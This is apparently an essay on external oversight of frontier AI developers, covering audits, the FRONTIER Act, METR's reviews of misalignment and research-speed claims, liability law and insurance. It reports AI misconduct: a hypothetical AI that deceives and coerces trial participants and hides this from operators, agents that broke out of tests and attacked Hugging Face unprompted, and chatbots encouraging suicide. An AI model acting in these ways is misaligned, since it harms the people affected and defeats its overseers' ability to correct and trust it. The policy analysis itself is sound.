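A developer that signs a statement about its own filters is still vouching for itself, so legislators and some developers want outsiders to check. These audits can cover very different things. An assessor may check only that a company has procedures for managing risk, or that its staff followed them. A more ambitious assessor judges whether the procedures are good enough, or whether a particular model is safe enough for a particular use.

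The hypothetical developer can pass some of these checks and fail others. Suppose the hired team beat the filters in 180 hours, and the developer then lowered the limit in its stopping rule from 200 hours to 150 and published the change.

| What the assessor checks | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures exist (management-system certification) | Written policies, named roles, minutes of reviews | Pass: the company has a rule, and a manager in charge of it |
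| Staff followed them (compliance audit) | The published framework, the team's time sheets and report | Pass: nobody got through within 150 hours |
| Procedures are adequate (adequacy assessment) | How long real attackers persist | Fail: a criminal group can easily spend more than 150 hours |
| This model is safe enough for this use (review of the safety case) | The claims and test results for this model | Fail: anyone who works at it for 180 hours gets expert help with hacking |

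Adequate procedures and a safe model don't always go together. A weak rule about attack code would do little harm if the model couldn't write any, and a company with an excellent framework could still release an unsafe model if its testers missed a dangerous ability.

### Certifying the management system

The main standard for certification in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. To meet it, an organisation has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and decide how to treat those risks. It must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and record-keeping, and the organisation must justify leaving any out.

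A private certification body reads the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the management system runs as described. Certificates normally last three years, with smaller audits in between. Sampling can easily miss rare lapses. If one release in twenty skipped a required review and the certifier checked ten releases, it would have about a 60 percent chance of finding no lapse.

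The certificate does not show whether any model is safe. The organisation decides how much risk it will accept, so even a reckless company can qualify. It also chooses what the certificate covers, which may be a single product line. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have obtained certificates for particular AI services. A certificate is useful to a bank that wants to know whether a supplier keeps proper records. The invented developer could get one while keeping its 150-hour rule.

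Evidence on whether certificates change outcomes comes from ISO 9001, the older standard for quality management. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. The comparison cannot rule out that better-run firms are more likely to seek certificates, and ISO 9001 is not a safety standard. Even so, the small change in injuries is weak support for relying on management standards to prevent catastrophes. A similar study of ISO/IEC 42001 could count minor incidents, but catastrophes are too rare for it to detect an effect on them.

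A company can also have procedures in place while a safeguard isn't working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a misuse filter. The discovery led the company to raise its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An assessor who sent the filters forbidden requests might have found the gap in an afternoon, but a certifier who sampled policies and minutes would have had little chance of finding it.

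### Audits that the developer pays for

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. The audit must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the auditor must have "demonstrated competence". Bullock thinks this is too vague to guarantee a working system, because the law gives no agency explicit power to fill in the details. Financial auditors can apply long-established accounting rules, but frontier AI has no agreed equivalent.

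The developer also pays the auditor. Bullock expects a "race to the bottom" in which auditors compete to cause their clients the least trouble, with only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after an accident to deter companies from hiring a rubber-stamp auditor. He calls the audit provisions well designed but says Illinois lacks the capacity to run a technical auditing programme for companies based in other states.

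*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where owners normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy. The auditors in this group became about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

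That is much stronger evidence than a matched comparison, and it supports Bullock's prediction. How much of the remedy would carry over to AI depends on what the auditor checks. A second auditor can recount the hours on the hired team's time sheets, much as a second inspector can take another reading from a chimney. But no measurement can settle whether 150 hours is enough, and two honest assessors might disagree. Central assignment and payment could still help there, because they remove the assessor's reason to please the client even when nobody can check the assessor's judgment.

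The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a national version of the yearly compliance audit, with firmer rules. The developer and the auditor could not hold a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would get unredacted documents and access to staff and systems, and would have to describe any material departure from the framework. But the developer would still choose the auditor, so an auditor that hoped to be rehired the next year would have a reason to be lenient.

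### The FRONTIER Act's test of adequacy

The FRONTIER Act began as a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated for months. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but opposed passing it as written because it would have overridden too many state laws. Obernolte introduced the bill in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and it has not become law. In October, a rival draft leaked from Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) called it a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

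The bill would require more than a compliance check for developers above a high size threshold. Each would have to retain an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The organisation would report at least every six months and cover the company's internal use of its models as well as public releases. To get a licence, it would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its tests, methods, procedure for prescribing fixes and plan for keeping all of these up to date.

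The bill counts safeguards as "adequate" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. That is much looser than Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one in ten million per year for an event that kills 1,000 people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, such an event would cost $10 billion. A model that brought $1 billion a year in benefits could then pass the bill's test with any annual chance of that disaster below 10 percent, which is a million times Buhl and colleagues' limit.

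Some weighing of this kind is reasonable. A model that finds software flaws for defenders may prevent more damage than it causes, and an absolute limit would not account for that. But the people who would die in a disaster may share few of the benefits. The estimate of benefits will also come largely from the developer, and it will tend to be highest for the most capable models, so the law would allow more risk as capability grows. And the bill would have specialists in AI safety assess the economic value of a product, which they are not particularly qualified to do.

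The bill also mixes assessment of companies with assessment of models. The organisation examines a company's practices, but the test of adequacy compares the benefits and risks of a model. The organisation will therefore have to look at individual models, but developers don't have to wait for its findings before releasing them. A developer that releases four frontier models a year could release two between regular reports. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a supplemental report within seven days of a conclusion that new information or new abilities have invalidated an earlier finding.

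An assessor would risk its licence by being lenient. The department would have to revoke the licence if models the assessor had verified fell short, unless the assessor had identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. The assessor would be immune from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. The threat of losing its licence would give it a strong incentive to recommend every fix it can think of, which could distract from the important ones but would at least counteract the wish to keep the client happy.

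### What follows a finding of inadequacy

Suppose a verification organisation reports that a company's safeguards are inadequate and recommends stronger filters. The bill sets out these steps:

1. The organisation sends the report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the organisation in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
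3. Within another seven days, the organisation signs an opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department the main findings and the opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

None of those steps directly requires the developer to install stronger filters. The developer could face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an assessor, denying access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting the facts. But if it replied on time with a plan that the assessor judged too weak, it could argue that it had done everything the bill requires.

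Bullock had pointed out the same gap in the discussion draft, and Trahan's office signalled that it might close the gap. The July bill partly addresses it by telling the department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Those rules could make the fixes compulsory. But the clause is among provisions on licensing the assessors, so a developer could argue that Congress never gave the department that power over developers. Bullock warned that courts have lately been sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into such clauses, and he wanted the statute to state the enforcement power plainly.

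Only an imminent catastrophic risk leads to stronger action. The organisation must then refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The order would have to describe the conduct that creates the risk and state the conditions for lifting the order. This would improve on the government's June letter on Fable 5, which by Anthropic's account gave no specific details of the concern. In the wide range of cases where a company's safeguards are inadequate but disaster isn't imminent, the bill relies mainly on publicity and on any rules the department writes.

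The hypothetical developer falls below the size threshold for adequacy assessments, so it would need only the compliance audit, which it passes. The public would read that it had substantially complied with its framework.

### A review of an actual safety argument

METR has gone further than any audit law yet requires by reviewing the arguments in Anthropic's risk reports. In its August report, Anthropic claims it is "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned in all its behaviour without the company knowing. It supports this with four narrower claims, about experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad models, the training the current models received, and tests of those models. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

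Combining weak evidence into a strong conclusion is legitimate if the pieces can fail separately. Suppose each of the four lines of evidence would look reassuring 30 percent of the time even if the model were badly misaligned. If they are independent, all four would mislead the company together only 0.8 percent of the time. If one hidden cause could make all four misleading, the figure stays close to 30 percent. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could be such a cause, at least for the evidence that comes from testing. A compliance auditor would never need to ask about this, but it is a central question for someone reviewing the argument.

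METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing. After its feedback, they made only minor changes and did not alter any conclusion.

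The assessors' best guess in October was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

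A pass verdict alone would have hidden most of this. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, the conclusion holds for last summer's models but depends on a premise that becomes weaker with each more capable model. A regulator could respond by requiring better evidence about safeguards before the next release.

Outside review can also change a developer's argument. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, which it expected Anthropic to make in the public version.

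### Measuring the speed of research

In its November assessment, METR set out to estimate how much faster Anthropic's research was going and how much of that was due to AI, rather than starting from a document. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the work, or roughly six person-months. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

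METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Its main measurement, based on Anthropic's internal version of a public index of benchmark scores, gave 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, a rate that doubled with AI's contribution would have risen to only about 1.2 times the earlier rate without it.

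Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a factor of two, almost in the middle of these ranges, so an outside assessor with months of access could not say with confidence whether the company had crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, as saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed. Five days after the METR reports, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold.

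METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. The public August report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Outsiders who saw only the public report could not have known how much doubt it left out.

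Readers of the November assessment have a similar problem with METR. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic heavily redacted the evidence, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted material and describe that material in general terms. It acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgment more than would be ideal.

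Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, METR left out nothing important to its conclusions for any of the four companies. The secrets at stake in November, about how a company improves its models, were far more valuable to competitors.

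### Independence without a fee

An evaluator that takes no money from the companies it evaluates avoids the conflict of interest in the Gujarat audits but can have others. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He also considers METR too small for the task and objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has whenever it chooses.

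Some details of the November assessment support him. Bot Mutiny reports that partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

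METR's published findings are evidence against the strongest charge against its independence, that it only wants to please Anthropic. METR called Anthropic's risk report far from adequate and told readers that most of the key evidence was missing. But independence also depends on what happens after a damaging finding, and so far METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. The company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*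 (2026). These terms are better than letting the company veto findings, but they are company policy, which Anthropic can change. The FRONTIER Act would make access a legal duty and impose a daily fine for refusing it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) doubts that verification is the right task yet. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape control. She wants outside investigators to spend less effort testing the claims in a safety case and more effort producing new evidence, and to publish that evidence in enough detail for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. Publication would also expose evaluators who are too friendly to the companies.

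Cotra's argument is strongest for misalignment, where the science is weakest and a certificate of adequacy today would mostly record one assessor's opinion. Auditors can already check whether a company logged access to its weights or ran the tests it promised, and they gain nothing by waiting. The November assessment followed Cotra's approach, but most of its best evidence still ended up hidden, so investigators need some way to handle secrets that would help a competitor.

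The FRONTIER Act would partly address this. Federal or participating state officials who thought a redaction in a verification report was too broad could have the Commerce Department review it within 30 days, and the department could read the full text. A regulator could also send a second team, bound by the same secrecy, to repeat a sample of the first team's work, as in Gujarat. Repeating even a quarter of an investigation like METR's would take about seven more person-weeks, and the people who can do this work are already scarce.

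## Liability for harm after the fact

Liability applies after a model has hurt someone, whereas licences, filed reports and audits are mostly meant to catch a dangerous model beforehand. The victim sues, and a court decides whether the developer has to pay. No official needs to understand the model in advance, and nobody has to approve its release. Liability makes models safer only if developers expect to pay for harm and take more care as a result.

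### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose the invented developer releases its model under the weakened 150-hour rule. A criminal gets past the filters and uses the model to wreck equipment and records at a chain of hospitals, causing $300 million in damage. The criminal has no money, so the hospitals sue the developer.

In a negligence claim, the hospitals have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss the law compensates. The duty is often the easiest to show, because US law already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). Courts are more reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, so the hospitals have a stronger claim for ruined machines than for lost income.

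Proving a lack of care is harder. The hospitals have to name a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and that would have stopped the attack. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that not building the model doesn't count as such a precaution under current US law. The developer can also argue that the criminal would have carried out the attack with a competitor's model, or that nobody could have foreseen the crime.

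Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in a town or keeping wild animals. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability, which covers defective goods, as a mixture of strict and fault-based rules that varies from state to state. For a faulty design, many courts ask whether the maker could have used a reasonable alternative, which is close to asking whether it was careful.

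| | Negligence | Strict liability for dangerous activities | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hurdle | The developer owed the hospitals a duty of care | Running or releasing the model is abnormally dangerous | The model is a product, not a service |
| What went wrong | The developer left out a reasonable precaution | Nothing has to have gone wrong | The design or the warnings were defective |
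| Cause | The missing precaution would have prevented the attack | The activity's special danger caused the harm | The defect caused the harm |
| Developer's likely defence | The filters met the industry's standard | Courts have never put AI on the list | Software is a service |

### How much care is reasonable

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand reduced reasonable care to a formula. A precaution is due when B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the harm. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so P is best read as how much the precaution lowers the probability of the harm.

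Suppose a stronger filter costs $5 million a year. If it cuts the yearly chance of the $300 million attack from 4 percent to 1 percent, it prevents $9 million of expected harm, and a developer that doesn't use it is negligent. If it cuts the chance from 0.4 percent to 0.1 percent, it prevents only $900,000, and the developer may leave it out without being negligent. Without the filter, an attack would happen about once in 25 years in the first case and once in 250 years in the second. No model stays on the market long enough for anyone to tell from its record which case applies, and no one can tell from test scores either.

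The size of the harm is just as uncertain, because rare disasters can account for most of the average. If 99 attacks in 100 cost $300 million and the other costs $100 billion, the average is about $1.3 billion. The filter would then be worth buying even if it cut the yearly chance of an attack by only half a percentage point. An expert witness who thinks the worst attack is ten times rarer would reach a different answer, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two estimates.

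Courts seldom do this arithmetic. They look at industry standards and customs, but don't treat them as decisive. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court blamed a tugboat's owner for having no working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none, because a radio cost so little compared with the lost cargo. A frontier developer therefore might not escape liability by showing that its competitors' filters were just as weak.

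### A firm that cannot pay

Even a perfect court can't collect money a company doesn't have. A firm with $20 billion in assets might have a model with a 1 percent chance each year of doing $200 billion of harm. A precaution that cuts that chance to 0.5 percent is worth 0.5 percent of $200 billion, or $1 billion a year, to society. Under strict liability, it is worth only 0.5 percent of $20 billion, or $100 million a year, to the firm, because the firm can't lose more than it owns. If the precaution costs $400 million a year, the firm will rationally do without it.

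Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Negligence works slightly better in this example, because a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway. It avoids the whole 1 percent chance of losing $20 billion, an expected loss of $200 million. A $150 million precaution would therefore be worth the money to the firm under negligence but not under strict liability, provided a court could recognise that the precaution was required. Neither rule would get the firm to spend $400 million. Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap if insurers would sell enough of it.

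A company can run out of money over much smaller harms. Character Technologies, whose chatbot app Character.AI let users talk to invented personalities, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Several families had sued the company, saying their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company blamed its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Anyone who still has a claim will probably have to share what is left with the other creditors.

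The hypothetical developer is in a similar position. Over three years it spent $6 billion on AI and earned $3 billion, so the hospitals might already have trouble collecting their $300 million.

### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes punitive damages, on top of compensation, for accidents that are small enough for a defendant to pay for but could easily have become disasters. This would make defendants pay for the risk of uninsurable catastrophes before they happen.

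His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its operators. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That chance has an expected cost of $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives a further $20 million.

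This arithmetic does not account for how often such a risk comes to light. If only one reckless deployment in ten ended in a lawsuit, developers would pay an average of $200 million for each $2 billion risk, and awards would have to be ten times larger to compensate. The $20 billion firm also would never pay $180 billion of the $200 billion disaster, an expected shortfall of $1.8 billion a year at a 1 percent yearly chance. Awards of $3.6 billion would cover that if near misses reached court every two years, but if they reached court only every 20 years, each award would have to be $36 billion, which is again more than the firm could pay.

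So the scheme works only if warning shots are much more common than catastrophes. Weil accepts this, though he sees no strong reason to expect warning shots to be rare. In the discussion under his summary, he also accepts that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without making large ones less likely. He proposes basing the award on how much the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. That makes sense in principle, but the jury would have to estimate yet another number.

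Existing law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. The punitive damages in his example are 200 times the compensation, but the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy the Constitution. Legislators could drop the malice requirement, but they can't override a constitutional limit by statute.

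Weil's best reply to the objection that the chance of catastrophe is hard to estimate is that regulators face the same difficulty. A regulator who sets safety rules has to judge, at least implicitly, how large the risk is before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury at least knows how one system failed. Regulation therefore doesn't avoid the problem, but a regulator can revise a bad estimate the next year, while a $2 billion award based on one could ruin a company.

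OpenAI's July break-out would be a natural test of Weil's scheme. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, calls the reported loss of data "fairly benign", so ordinary damages might be small. Under Weil's scheme, the court would also consider how likely the same failure was to cause far greater harm.

### How far American law already reaches

In May 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues described three cases in which a developer might be liable under existing US law. In the first, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a company releases a model without reasonable safeguards and a criminal uses it to build a worm. The first case now reads like a more destructive version of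 the July break-out. OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, and Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

Claims are hardest to win when a criminal used the AI to cause the harm. Many courts hold that a third party's crime breaks the chain of causation if the defendant couldn't have foreseen it. Frontier developers will struggle to argue that they couldn't have foreseen such crimes, because their own frameworks list cyberattacks and bioweapons as risks. But some courts have protected gun makers from liability for shootings that were entirely foreseeable, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI in the same way.

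Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. In the case of the break-out, OpenAI stresses in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. That would not be a defence by itself in a California court, but the company could argue that it had no reason to expect such an attack.

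The incidents have also made strict liability more popular. Porcaro compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, where debris may land in unexpected places even if the crew is careful. He would make both the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it liable for the whole harm, so juries would not have to decide what good AI research looks like. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

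Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, not stolen data. Courts are also slow to add activities to those it covers, and they usually stop applying it once a dangerous object has left its maker's hands. That last limit would exempt a developer that publishes its weights. If legislators removed the exemption, they could deter open releases altogether. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, counts the loss of open-source development among the big downsides of strict liability.

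Product liability depends on whether a chatbot is a product, which is disputed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about Character.AI, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims go ahead in 2025. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) reads the decision as treating the app as a product so long as the defect lies in its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reads it more narrowly, as leaving the question open. The case settled before the court could decide the claims. In the consolidated California suits, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" (National Law Review), a description that would defeat the product claims if the judge accepted it.

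### Nine states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. The main charge is that the company promoted its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

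*Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the states rely on consumer protection laws. An attorney general therefore has much less to prove than a private claimant, and can usually win by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Causation is a serious problem in the private suits because many things contribute to a suicide. The consumer protection approach also won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

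OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Strong safeguards would help OpenAI defend against a claim of carelessness, but they are only a partial defense against the charge that it promised more safety than it delivered. A company could also protect itself from that charge by promising less, as it could under SB 53.

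### Europe's new directive and the one it dropped

The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, while American courts are divided on the question. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it is not at fault, but not for money they lose.

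The directive also eases the burden of proof. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology is too complex for the claimant to explain fully, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. But only individuals can claim compensation. A patient injured when the hospital's machines failed could sue the hypothetical developer, but the hospital could not recover its $300 million under the directive.

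A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for negligence by letting courts presume, in certain cases, that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, the parties that support the Commission's president split over whether to revive it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens want developers to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said the AI Act was already a full rulebook, though parts of it are not yet in force.

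The Dutch Green politician Kim van Sparrentak wants a new act to cover testing and development as well. This would fill a gap, because the Product Liability Directive concerns products that have reached the market and so probably would not cover a break-out from an internal test like OpenAI's.

### The safety case as evidence

A safety case is directly relevant to negligence because it records which dangers the developer considered, which precautions it took, and why it thought those precautions were enough. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* recommends keeping test records, monitoring logs and evidence of human oversight for this purpose. Without a written argument, a developer would have to reconstruct its reasons years later from emails and memory.

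A safety case can also help plaintiffs. If the hospitals obtained the hypothetical developer's safety case, they would learn that a hired team had beaten the filters in 180 hours and that the company had then lowered its limit to 150. This would be very strong evidence that the attack was foreseeable. The developer's clean compliance audit would do little to rebut it, because the audit tested only the weaker rule. Under strict liability the safety case would matter less, because the developer's care is no defence.

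Legislators can decide how much weight such evidence carries. By default, US courts treat a breach of a safety law as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, but treat compliance as only one sign of care. If a statute required developers to test for dangerous abilities, the hospitals could therefore point to a definite standard. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary standards have some of this effect, since courts consult them when deciding what was reasonable.

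A statute can also protect developers. As introduced, California's SB 813 would have given a developer a defence against some claims if an approved private body had certified its system, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a safe harbour of this kind could lock in current safety practices while the science is still developing. The version the governor signed in September 2026 creates a voluntary framework for independent assessments, which Senator Jerry McNerney's office says takes effect on 1 January.

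That warning applies especially to safety cases. If a regulator's approval gave full immunity, one faulty premise that the regulator missed would leave the public with an unsafe model and no claim for damages. It would be better to let the developer offer the approved case as strong evidence of care, and to let claimants rebut it by showing that the developer hid a test result or ignored a later warning.

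### How much weight liability can bear

Supporters of liability argue that developers know their own models best. If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would look for the cheapest ways to prevent it, including ones that no rule yet specifies. Weil thinks only strict liability achieves this fully, because under negligence developers need only follow established practice. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that companies may find it harder to capture courts in many states than one agency.

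All of this depends on victims finding out who harmed them. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. If only one victim in ten can trace the harm to a model, its developer pays for only a tenth of the harm. Courts could multiply damages by ten, which is a traditional use of punitive damages, but they would need to know what share of victims can trace the harm. A developer that hosts its own model may have logs of what the criminal asked, but it has no such record if the criminal runs a copy made from published weights. Weil accepts that liability can't handle election interference, or the harm caused when one company's open release leads its competitors to rush.

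Claims can also take years or even decades to reach judgment, and most settle first, so few cases clarify the law. Careful companies may respond to the threat of liability in the meantime, but the least careful may not. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, but their estimates of the yearly chance of disaster range from 0.1 to 3 percent. The developer with the lowest estimate fears damages least, so it will probably release first and take the fewest precautions. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this a strong reason to require some precautions of every developer, whatever it believes about its own model.

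Liability has a more basic problem with irreversible harm, because compensation can't restore the dead and no court will hear a claim after a catastrophe that destroys the legal system. It can help prevent such an event only by making companies pay for smaller accidents first, so Weil's argument depends on those accidents happening. Agents have broken out of tests several times since July without doing great damage, which suggests that some kinds of failure give warnings, but an engineered pathogen might give none. Liability is therefore a reasonable main instrument for harm on the scale of the hospital attack, where the victims know what happened and the developer can pay most of the damages, but a poor one for a pandemic.

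## Insurance as a form of oversight

A developer that might owe damages can pay an insurer to bear part of the loss. The insurer then has its own money at stake, which gives it a reason to find out how dangerous the model is. An auditor, by contrast, mostly wants its client to hire it again, and a licensed private verifier risks its licence but doesn't pay for the harm. Legal scholars call the use of insurers to make their clients safer "regulation by insurance".

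Insurance as a form of oversight depends on liability law, because an insurer pays only what a court could make its client pay. If courts excuse developers whenever a criminal misuses a model, insurers face no claims for that misuse. In comments on a California report, the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that insurance probably won't work without liability.

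### What an insurer can do

Suppose the hypothetical developer applies for insurance. The underwriter, who decides whether to insure it and at what price, can refuse or require stronger filters first. The insurer can charge a lower premium for better safeguards, and a deductible makes the developer pay the first part of any loss. During the policy, the insurer can hire its own team to attack the filters. After an accident, it can refuse to pay if the developer broke the terms.

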